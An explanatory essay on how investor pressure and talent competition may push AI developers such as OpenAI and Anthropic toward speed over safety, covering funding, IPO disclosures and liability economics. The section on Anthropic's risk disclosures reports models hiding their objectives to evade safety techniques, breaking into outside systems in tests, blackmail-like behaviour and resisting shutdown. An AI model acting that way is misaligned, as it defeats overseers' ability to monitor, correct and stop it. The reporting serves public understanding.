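# How investor pressure can push AI developers toward unsafe speed, and how competition for talent can replace cautious researchers

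## Who pays for AI development and who can slow it down

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which makes Grok and belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. These companies, *developers* for short, rely on other people's money and a fairly small pool of skilled researchers, neither of which they can produce for themselves.

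Relying on investors or researchers might make a developer less careful. Investors who profit when a product ships early may push for speed. A researcher who refuses dangerous work may find that a colleague does it instead. Neither outcome is certain, since investors can also lose money in a disaster, and a researcher who is hard to replace can bargain. Judging how strong these effects are requires knowing where the money comes from, what developers give up by being cautious, and who has the power to hold a project back.

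### What the money buys

To train a model, developers run huge amounts of text, images and computer code through specialised chips for weeks or months, while software adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the output. The chips sit in data centres, which need land, cooling and a great deal of electricity. The finished model still needs chips, because it computes every answer afresh. The industry calls this computing power *compute*. Developers also pay researchers' salaries, but compute is usually their largest expense.

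OpenAI spends far more than it earns. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, cites audited figures, revealed by the writer Ed Zitron, that show the company had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. Nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. By late 2026, OpenAI's operating loss was around $13.5 billion in a single quarter, according to *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026). The Paypers reports that OpenAI projects it will spend roughly $122 billion on compute for research alone in 2028 and burn $85 billion in cash, even if sales double that year.

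OpenAI (2026) justifies spending far ahead of sales by describing a loop. More compute produces more capable models, better models make better products, better products bring in more users and revenue, and the revenue pays for more compute. This is a pitch to investors and warrants the usual skepticism. But executives who believe it will see a delay as a loss that grows, because a developer that falls behind this year has less to spend on catching up next year.

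Anthropic could pay its present bills without new investors. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that in the first half of 2026 it had about $3.45 billion of cash left after paying for operations and equipment. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised over the company's life and $131 billion still on hand. Anthropic needs capital because it has promised to buy computing capacity and equipment under seven contracts, worth $630 billion in all by Tully's count. It must pay about $441 billion of that (70%) whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz puts its total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

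Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the $441 billion equals about six and a half years of revenue. This comparison overstates the strain, because the payments fall due over years and revenue has been growing fast. But the payments are fixed even if revenue falls, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time.

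### Who supplies it

Developers raise most of this money by selling shares. A share is part ownership of a company and often carries a vote. A company's *valuation* is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. In March 2026, investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion. That valuation included the new money, so the investors were buying about 14% of the company. OpenAI's rounds in October 2024 and March 2025 were smaller, at $6.6 billion and $40 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026).

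Venture firms buy shares in young private companies, expecting large gains on a few to make up for disappointing returns on the rest. Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz invested in OpenAI's March round, alongside larger investment funds. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, and The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* names Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia as the leaders. Three of those four had also invested in OpenAI in March. An investor that owns part of both companies has less reason to care which one wins, but may still want both to grow fast.

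Cloud and chip companies put in the largest sums. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon put $50 billion into OpenAI's March round, while Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, put in $30 billion each. Amazon rents out computing capacity and Nvidia designs the chips, so both can profit from a developer's expansion as suppliers as well as shareholders. OpenAI gets $35 billion of Amazon's money only if it lists on a stock exchange or reaches a technological milestone.

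OpenAI's listed backers include the sovereign funds MGX of Abu Dhabi and Temasek of Singapore, which invest state wealth. The investment firm Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading OpenAI's autumn round, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). Individuals have also begun to invest, putting more than $3 billion into the March round through their banks.

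That autumn round has gone badly. OpenAI set out in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December, Kitson reports, it was seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and still struggling to close. At a quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion, $20 billion would last about four and a half months. This estimate ignores any cash in reserve and includes operating costs that use no cash, such as shares given to staff. A developer that has just cut its price will find it harder to turn away a demanding investor than one with more offers than it needs.

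All these shareholders have *limited liability*, which means they can lose only what they invested. If a developer's product caused a trillion dollars of damage, someone who had paid $1,000 for shares would lose at most $1,000. Once the company's assets and insurance ran out, the victims, or governments that chose to help them, would bear the remaining loss. Economists call this an *externality*, a cost that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it.

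### Who has listed on the stock market

In an *initial public offering* (IPO), a company sells shares to the general public for the first time, and afterwards anyone can trade them on an exchange. In the United States, the company must first file a prospectus on Form S-1 that describes its finances and the risks to investors. The attraction is the size of public markets, which Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, called "much bigger than the private markets" in an interview carried by Fortune (2026).

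SpaceX, along with xAI, was the first to go public, in June 2026. RTTNews reported that SpaceX planned to sell around 556 million shares at $135 each, and the company raised $75 billion.

Anthropic followed on November 19 with the largest IPO in history, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The company had set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for ordinary savers (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) put the company's valuation at $1.5 trillion. That implies about 18 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes shareholders' wealth by about $18 billion. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

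OpenAI has not listed. It filed a confidential draft prospectus in June, and Kitson gives the first half of 2027 as its present target. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, told Fortune in September that it would be ill-advised to go public now "given everything happening with safety". Kitson instead attributes the delay to sceptical markets and pressure from Anthropic's flotation. The flotation cannot be the whole reason, because Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing two months before Anthropic's shares began trading. Outsiders cannot tell how much safety influenced the decision. On the terms that Bloomberg Law reported, the delay also holds back Amazon's $35 billion unless OpenAI reaches the milestone first.

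Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to companies that have long been publicly traded and can draw on advertising profits. Even so, Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both *public benefit corporations*, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must also consider the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. None of these interests has a fixed weight, so directors can accept a lower profit for the sake of safety, but much depends on their judgement.

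### What safety practice consists of, and what it costs

*Safety practice* is whatever a developer does to find and reduce danger. Before a release, staff test whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it deceives its users or evades their control. They add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests and running a second system to block harmful answers. Outside experts may repeat the tests. If the results are bad, the developer can delay the release, restrict who gets access or pause training. Most large developers have also published a *safety framework*, a policy that lists the dangerous abilities they test for and the steps they will take if they find them.

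All of this takes time, which delays revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model raised sales by a tenth, a figure invented for illustration, four extra weeks of testing would delay roughly $520 million in revenue, while the bill for reserved computing capacity stayed the same. The real effect could be far larger if customers moved to a rival in the meantime.

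Testing also uses chips that could otherwise serve customers or train the next model. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tully, so giving 5% of it to safety work would cost $280 million a quarter. Safeguards can reduce sales more directly, because a filter that blocks dangerous requests will also block some harmless ones, and customers notice. Some safety work pays for itself, since businesses want software that behaves predictably. Precautions conflict most with profit when they guard against rare, very large harms, which customers do not see and which fall mostly on other people.

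### Who can slow a project

Executives have the most direct control because they set release dates and divide staff and compute between safety and everything else. Yet Semafor reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the head of Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down unilaterally. In the same period, Altman called for an international body that could slow development when necessary. This position is convenient for companies that want to keep selling, but it is also what one would expect in a *race*, a contest in which arriving first brings a large reward and a developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.

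Boards of directors can dismiss executives. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of its directors, and a nonprofit foundation keeps control of OpenAI, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Files Confidentially for IPO, Following Anthropic's Move Toward Public Markets* (2026).

*Investor pressure* is any means by which investors change a developer's choices. They can vote their shares, attach conditions to their money, decline to provide more, or state their wishes privately. They can use these tools to push for speed, but an investor who feared a disaster could also use them to demand more testing.

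Researchers can object, refuse an assignment or resign, and they often see a problem before anyone else. How much a refusal achieves depends on *replaceability*, the degree to which someone else does the refused work anyway.

Governments can require tests, forbid a release or restrict the supply of chips. A government can also impose a *common rule*, a limit that binds every developer in its territory, and so remove their fear of losing ground to a more reckless competitor there. Developers abroad are not bound by it unless their governments agree to something similar.

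### The two causal chains

The worry about investors is a chain of four steps, and it breaks if any one of them fails.

1. Investors hear mostly about the benefits of AI and little about its dangers. If they already understand the dangers, better information will change nothing.
2. They press the developer for speed. This requires both a wish for speed and some means of getting it, which founders with enough votes or enough cash may be able to resist.
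3. The developer cuts its safety practice to go faster. It might instead find the time elsewhere, by hiring more people or dropping other products.
4. The models it releases are more dangerous than they would otherwise have been. If the lost work was mostly paperwork, the danger hardly changes.

The worry about talent concerns *cautious researchers*, who would refuse or delay some work because of its risk, even though equally skilled colleagues would accept it.

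1. The cautious researcher refuses a piece of work, or leaves the company over it.
2. The developer gives the work to someone less cautious. With so few people able to do it, the search may take months or fail.
3. The work goes ahead, at much the same speed and with fewer precautions. A refusal can still have an effect here if it persuades colleagues, the public or a government.
4. The workforce is now less cautious on average, although nobody in it has changed their mind. This is a *composition effect*, and it makes the next refusal less likely.

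## What investors are told about benefits and dangers

At least one AI developer has told investors a lot about the dangers of AI, although the worry about investor pressure starts from the claim that they hear mostly about the benefits. In October 2026 Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that advanced AI might endanger humanity, and within a month they had bought $81.3 billion of its shares. But the warning came after years of private fundraising, and Anthropic wrote it under a law designed to protect shareholders, which deals with everyone else only indirectly.

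### Private fundraising

A developer that sells shares privately to venture firms, funds and wealthy individuals does not have to publish a prospectus, because American law treats such buyers as able to ask their own questions. The company must not mislead them, but it does not have to give them a list of risks, and outsiders rarely learn what it told them.

Most of what outsiders know about these conversations comes from leaks. The Information reported that one director proposed a campaign to promote benefits such as drug discovery at a meeting early in 2026 between Anthropic and its investors and advisers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, refused. "The stakes here are more existential," he said, according to someone who was there. That summer Anthropic ran a television commercial that opened with dark images, including a row of tombstones.

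Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, also took questions from prospective investors in San Francisco before the prospectus came out, according to a CNBC report relayed in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*. The report does not include their questions, but a June note for investors from PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private firms, gives some idea of their interests. PitchBook's analysts wanted to learn from the prospectus who would supply Anthropic after 2029 and whether the founders would keep control.

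### What the law makes a company disclose

A company that sells shares to the public must describe its *material* risks. The US Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. For events that may never happen, the court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that materiality depends on both the probability of the event and its size. An unlikely disaster can therefore be material if it would hurt the company badly enough.

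The test measures harm by its effect on shareholders. In a hypothetical case, criminals use a developer's model in a cyberattack that costs the public $500 billion, and the developer pays $20 billion in settlements and loses $5 billion in sales. The company must warn shareholders about losses like this $25 billion. It has to mention the public's remaining $480 billion loss only to the extent that it might lead to more lawsuits, tighter regulation or fewer customers.

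The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which reviews prospectuses, has the same focus. When Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to Anthropic's public offering, she called on the SEC to protect investors and on Congress to put safeguards on AI development, in line with each body's powers (Direct Message News, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”*, 2026).

Shareholders can sue if a prospectus contains a material falsehood or leaves out a material fact. The State of AI, a website, argues that this gives Anthropic's warnings more weight than its earlier statements had. Talking about extinction used to carry little risk for the company and helped it stand out as the careful developer, but now it could be sued over what it writes. That is fair, but a company can get into trouble for omitting a risk and almost never for including a remote one, so its lawyers will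 include nearly everything. A warning in a prospectus is therefore good evidence that management has thought about a danger, but weak evidence that management thinks it likely.

### How Anthropic described the dangers

Anthropic's IPO filing has 69,800 words on risk, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Meta's had 15,600. Length is a poor measure of candour, however, since the filing from Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, had 50,400. SpaceX is a more useful comparison because it also develops AI. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks among Anthropic's 335, against 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX.

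ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full the sentence that drew the most attention. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised", both inside the company and by outsiders, that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people built or ran it without proper safeguards. The sentence names nobody who holds this view and gives no probability. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor would read "concerns have been raised" quite differently alongside that estimate.

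Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible, and that it plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

His criticism applies more to that sentence than to some of the others. Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". It disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, and that models had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down. It called its safeguards against misuse "incomplete" and said that people had already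 got around some of them. Anyone who read the whole section would learn a good deal about how AI might go wrong.

Investors would learn less about who would be harmed. Anthropic warned that its models might improve faster than its safety measures, and said this could lead to more safety incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation, which "could adversely affect our business". *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), a hostile reading, cites a similar passage, in which Anthropic wrote that flaws in today's models could pass into later ones and become hard to detect or fix. Anthropic then described the damage this could do to its own ability to release advanced and useful models.

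In its passage on insurance, Anthropic comes closest to admitting how much harm outsiders might suffer. It wrote that after a catastrophe, the insurance industry as a whole might not have "sufficient capacity" to cover the harm. Shareholders could then own a company facing claims it cannot pay, and victims may get no compensation from anyone. Anthropic also addressed harm to the public when it wrote that AI could concentrate wealth and power in ways that might "harm society".

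Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, compared the filing with a register of 103 AI harms that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, found that the filing mentions overreliance on AI once and does not mention *deskilling*, the loss of ability among people who let a machine do their work. His register includes a Polish doctor whose skills declined in this way. One would expect this gap under the materiality test, because a doctor who loses skills is unlikely to sue Anthropic and may become a more reliable customer.

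Some of the risks that Anthropic listed come from its own caution. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning that the company's stance on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". The Department of War had already designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company refused to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. It also warned that opponents might use its public statements about AI risk against it in court. Shareholders therefore have reason to worry that speaking honestly about dangerous models, as well as building them, might lower the share price.

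The messages to the public and to investors differ most on *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay for the general public, says that this could do enormous good but might also raise the risk of humans losing control. The prospectus warns investors that AI might progress beyond the company's ability to make new models safe. But Mowshowitz also found that self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Max Tegmark, who campaigns against the race to build such systems, accuses the company of boasting to prospective investors that self-improvement is its "competitive advantage". Tegmark is not a neutral witness to private meetings, but his accusation is consistent with Mowshowitz's reading of the filing.

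### The roadshow and the sale

In the weeks before a company goes public, its executives and bankers present it to large investors in a *roadshow*. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that the company must make its prospectus and all earlier drafts public at least 15 days before the roadshow. Investors can therefore read the written warnings before they hear the sales pitch.

Anthropic's pitch to investors emphasized AI's benefits and presented its dangers as something for the company to manage. In the roadshow video, Amodei said that "we can create an age of miracles" in which humanity solves problems that have defeated it for millennia. He added that the company must manage the technology's risks carefully while delivering its benefits and running a viable business, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

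Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reports that the company planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 but sold 980 million at $83. This raised about $17 billion more than the original plan would have at the top of its price range. Krudy also quotes two sceptics, whose objections did not concern danger. Will Hobbs, an investment chief at Brooks Macdonald, thought the valuation was too high given the unknowns about the market and Anthropic's defences against competitors. The investor Ken Fisher said that buyers often find a better price long after a flotation.

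As trading opened, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it would not give in to business pressure. Eleven days later, the company announced that it would wait 14 days before using its most advanced models to improve future ones, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not pace its development unless the whole industry did. Two weeks is a short delay, but anyone who bought shares based on that conclusion had underestimated how much the company would do without the rest of the industry.

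### What analysts and investors say about catastrophe

In September 2026, as Anthropic prepared for its stock market listing, some of its staff said publicly that AI could escape control and destroy humanity. Reporters then asked people in finance whether this bothered them. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating company S&P, answered "No" in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*. He explained that the question of whether a company might end civilisation doesn't necessarily come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of the research group Bloomberg Intelligence said that attention was on revenue because these companies had grown so fast.

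The article also explains why frightening talk might help sales. If AI is powerful enough to threaten everyone, companies and governments will have to buy it to defend themselves. Singh also thought the publicity was useful, saying, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow."

This argument works only for some dangers. Customers who fear hackers armed with AI have a reason to buy an AI system that finds security holes, but those who fear that the system itself will slip out of control have a reason to wait. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said some investors also think that talk of doom could backfire by prompting the White House to take a share of the company, which would dilute other shareholders' stakes. In his experience, investors are "all over the map".

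Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, thought it significant that Anthropic's own founder had estimated the odds of disaster. But as an investor he worried far more about operational and security failures. His example was CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after it released a faulty software update. Malek was judging accidents by their effect on a portfolio, as his job requires. He and the other three people were chosen by a reporter, so their views may not represent investors generally, and two of the four are analysts who advise on other people's money, but none of them claimed to be unaware of the warnings.

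Some of Anthropic's existing investors wanted Amodei to curb his talk of catastrophe, according to reporting by The Information cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Another Anthropic investor told Axios that the warnings were credible, and doubted that anyone else in the industry was willing or able to speak as candidly. The investors who complained had heard the warnings, and may have thought they were false, or true but bad for business.

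### Why shareholders are more optimistic than other informed people

Even if everyone in the market read every warning, the people who bought the shares would still be less worried about the dangers than the readers as a whole. The economist Edward Miller explained the mechanism in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977). Investors disagree about what a share is worth, and a company has a limited number to sell, so the shares go to the optimists, who bid the most. Pessimists stay away, and they can push the price down only if they *sell short*, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less.

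The effect can be large. In a simple example, 100 investors agree that a share will be worth $100, or nothing if an AI disaster ruins the company. Their estimates of the chance of disaster are spread evenly from 0.5% to 50%. Each can buy one share, and the company has 20 for sale.

An investor who puts the chance of disaster at 10% will pay up to $90. Of the 100 investors, 20 put it at 10% or less, so the company can sell all its shares for $90. These new owners put the chance at about 5% on average, compared with about 25% for the whole group. If all 100 had agreed on 25%, the price would have been only $75. Disagreement alone raised the price by $15 and left the company owned by the investors least worried about disaster.

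Shares in private companies come close to meeting Miller's conditions for overpricing, because outsiders can seldom sell them short. Now that Anthropic has listed, pessimists can bet against it, which should reduce the effect. Their bets will mostly concern ordinary failures, though, because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

Real investors also disagree about profits, perhaps more than they disagree about danger, so someone who fears a disaster but expects very large sales may outbid a less worried investor. Index funds buy every share on a list, regardless of the risks at any one company. The gap between owners and everyone else is therefore probably smaller than in the example. Owners should still be less worried on average, so executives who ask their shareholders how much risk is acceptable should expect them to accept more than equally well-informed people who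 chose not to buy.

### Whether investors are ignorant or indifferent

Some investors may not know the dangers. Ordinary savers who bought Anthropic's shares are unlikely to have read the risk section closely. Private investors in other developers may have heard far less about the dangers than Anthropic's did, and SpaceX devoted much less space to its warnings. Anthropic is probably the most open of these companies about the risk of catastrophe, so its prospectus is a poor guide to what its rivals tell investors.

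Professional investors in Anthropic are much less likely to have been unaware of the danger. The warnings had been in the headlines for weeks, and the people who asked Amodei to soften them knew what they were objecting to. The high price does not show what these investors believed. They may have dismissed the danger as remote, or they may have taken it seriously but decided that it made no difference to their returns, since extinction would wipe out every other investment too. Another hundred pages of risk factors would not change either view.

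Chakravorti proposes a different document, a "Public Risk Statement" setting out the harms a developer's products cause other people. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but he says its disclosures so far describe effort rather than results. A fuller account would help regulators, customers and the public, and Chakravorti believes it would also matter to shareholders, because some of these harms will eventually cost them money. If a harm never does, disclosing it gives shareholders no financial reason to ask for a slower release.

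## Why a fully informed investor may still prefer speed

An investor can know exactly how dangerous a model is and still profit from an early release. Someone who owns shares in a single developer weighs the chance that it wins the market against the chance that a catastrophe ruins it. This calculation leaves out the damage to everyone else, so learning more about that damage does not change the result.

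### A worked example

Suppose one company will win the market for advanced AI and the others will get nothing. An investor who owns one of the contestants, and cares only about money, would value it at:

(1 − p) × w × V

Here p is the chance of a catastrophe that makes the company worthless, w is its chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, and V is the value of the prize. In this invented case, V is $2,000 billion, and a catastrophe would cost outsiders $10,000 billion. If the developer releases its finished model now, p is 4% and w is 30%. Six months of testing would cut p to 2%, but rivals would use the time, and w would fall to 24%.

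- Release now: 0.96 × 0.30 × $2,000 billion = $576 billion
- Test first: 0.98 × 0.24 × $2,000 billion = $470.4 billion

Speed is worth $105.6 billion more to the investor than testing, while testing would spare outsiders an expected $200 billion in losses (2% of $10,000 billion). Even a risk-averse investor would prefer speed, because both plans pay either the full prize or nothing, and speed gives the better chance of the prize, at 28.8% against 23.5%.

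Most of what the investor loses by testing is not lost to society. Testing costs the investor $117.6 billion by lowering the chance of winning, and gains the investor $12 billion by lowering the chance of catastrophe. If this developer does not win, a rival does, so the $117.6 billion goes to the rivals' shareholders. If a catastrophe would destroy the prize for everyone, the industry as a whole gains $40 billion from the testing, on top of the $200 billion that outsiders gain. This assumes that the rivals' own models are no more dangerous.

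The economist Gan modeled three competing developers in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan estimated that the contest for the prize accounts for about 65% of the extra risk from racing if development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if that chance is 25%. Most of the rest arises because each developer ignores the danger its speed creates for the others.

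Changing one assumption at a time shows what would make testing the better choice for the investor:

| Assumption | In the example | Testing wins if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning after testing | 24% | above 29.4% |
| Chance of catastrophe if released now, with testing halving it | 4% | above 33.3% |
| Prize after an early release | $2,000 billion | below $1,633 billion |
| Prize after testing | $2,000 billion | above $2,449 billion |
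| Share of outsiders' losses that the investor bears | 0% | above 52.8% |

The result depends far more on the chance of winning than on the danger. Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe at up to 25%. An investor who applied that figure to this release, and believed that testing would halve it, would still choose speed. But if testing lowered the developer's chance of winning by only half a percentage point, the same investor would choose to test even at the original 4% risk.

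### Why liability may not repair this

The usual remedy for an externality is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. Releasing now adds two percentage points to the chance of having to pay, so the investor would still prefer it unless the bill after a catastrophe reached $5,280 billion. That is more than two and a half times the prize and about three and a half times Anthropic's valuation when it listed, and no court could collect it from the company. The formula already assumes that a catastrophe leaves the investor with nothing, and limited liability means the investor can't lose more than that.

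In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed people and companies that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000. Such people and companies take up dangerous activities too readily and take too little care over them. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

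The type of liability also matters. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under a *negligence* rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Negligence gives the company a stronger incentive to be careful, because taking enough care removes the liability altogether. If courts accepted six months of testing as enough care, the payment needed in the example would halve to $2,640 billion, which is still more than the prize.

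Compulsory insurance could work better, because the developer pays before anything goes wrong. Full cover at a fair price would cost $400 billion for an immediate release and $200 billion after testing. After these premiums, the investor would have $176 billion from an immediate release or $270.4 billion with testing, and so would do better with testing. But the insurer has to be able to check the testing. Shavell shows that if insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are, compulsory full cover removes the customers' incentive to take any care.

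The insurer must also be able to pay $10,000 billion, and Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI, suggests that developers insure one another through a jointly owned company, as nuclear power companies do. They could also sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose money if a specified disaster happens. These arrangements would raise more money, but probably far less than $10,000 billion.

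The same paper discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil to impose extra damages after a near miss, when the company can still pay. Suppose near misses are ten times as common as catastrophes, and the chance of one is 40% if the developer releases now and 20% if it tests. A penalty of $528 billion would then make the investor indifferent between releasing and testing. A company worth $576 billion could barely pay that, but courts would have to agree on what counts as a near miss and how bad it might have been.

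Ordinary liability works better for smaller disasters. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, judged that a sudden bill of $20 billion could bankrupt many AI start-ups but not the largest technology companies. It was doubtful then whether Anthropic could pay, but it has since built up $131 billion in cash and now could. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, nevertheless came to doubt that inability to pay is the main problem. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in reserve for accidents, because the race for market share matters more. That is an appeal to intuition, but it fits the example, where even with no liability the investor would choose testing if the delay did not help rivals.

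### Why limited losses make risk attractive

In the example, speed offers a better chance of the same prize. Jensen and Meckling (1976) showed that owners whose losses are limited can profit from a risk even when it adds nothing to the total expected return.

Suppose a company owes lenders $100 and can choose between two projects. The safe one pays $120 for certain, which leaves $20 for shareholders after the debt. The risky one pays either $200 or $40, with equal chances, so it also pays $120 on average. If it succeeds, shareholders keep $100, and if it fails, they get nothing. Their average return is $50, and the extra $30 comes from the lenders, who receive $70 on average instead of $100.

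Jensen and Meckling compare the shareholders' position to a *call option*, the right to buy something later at a fixed price. Shareholders can in effect buy the company back from its lenders by repaying the debt, or walk away if the company is worth less than the debt. Wider swings in the company's value make this right more valuable, because shareholders keep the gains while lenders bear much of the loss.

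Lenders can protect themselves by charging more, restricting what the company does with the money, or refusing to lend. Jensen and Meckling point out that nobody would lend $100 million to a business whose owner had put in only $10,000. People whom an AI catastrophe would harm bear risk as lenders do, but they have no contract with the developer and cannot charge for the risk or refuse it. A government would have to set conditions on their behalf.

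### Investors who share in the damage

Investors also live in the world that a catastrophe would damage. Someone whose shares would be worth $1 million with testing would gain about $224,000 from speed. If the catastrophe would kill them, speed adds two percentage points to their chance of dying, so they should refuse it if they value their life at more than about $11 million. Many people with modest holdings would refuse.

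A billionaire with most of their fortune in the company might still prefer speed, and a professional fund manager may keep personal fears out of decisions about clients' money. Rivalry further weakens the motive for caution. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a loss that would fall equally on all competitors does not affect when each one releases.

This argument has a purely financial version for investors who own a little of everything. Large pension and index funds hold shares in most listed companies, so they are sometimes called *universal owners*. If one company damages the rest of the economy, their other holdings suffer. Madison Condon's *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), which ECGI's *The battle for investor influence* summarises, applies this to climate change, arguing that such funds have reason to demand lower emissions across an industry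 even if some companies in it earn less. Gordon's *Systematic Stewardship* (2022) makes a broader case that fund managers should support shareholder proposals that reduce risks to the whole market, because investors care about risk as well as returns.

Universal ownership reverses the result of the example. A fund that owns 5% of every developer has no financial reason to prefer that any one of them wins, and its share of the industry's $40 billion gain from testing is $2 billion. If half the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other companies in which the fund also owns 5%, testing is worth another $5 billion to it.

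Real funds fall short of this. OpenAI is not publicly listed, so an ordinary index fund cannot buy its shares. Much of the harm might also fall on people's health, public services or unlisted businesses, none of which appear in a fund's portfolio.

Even a fund that would benefit from restraint may do little to bring it about. If the manager in the example charges 0.1% of assets a year, the $7 billion gain raises its income by only $7 million a year, while competing funds benefit from its campaign for free. *Will Systematic Stewardship Save the Planet?* notes that the largest institutional investors hold almost 80% of the American stock market, but argues that they have neither the incentives nor the competence to make companies cut emissions. ECGI reports a similar criticism, that no single investor takes responsibility for overseeing the companies they all own. Overseeing AI safety would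 probably be even harder, since a fund can compare emissions from year to year but has no such figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe.

### Customers who notice accidents

A careless developer can also lose sales. In the example, testing becomes the better choice if releasing early would shrink the prize by more than 18%, or if customers would pay enough extra for a tested model to increase the prize by more than 22%. Businesses have good reason to pay for reliability because they answer to their own customers when a model makes a mistake.

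Tsoy (2026) modelled this incentive in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In the model, a provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation or pays the fine, and the provider is not liable.

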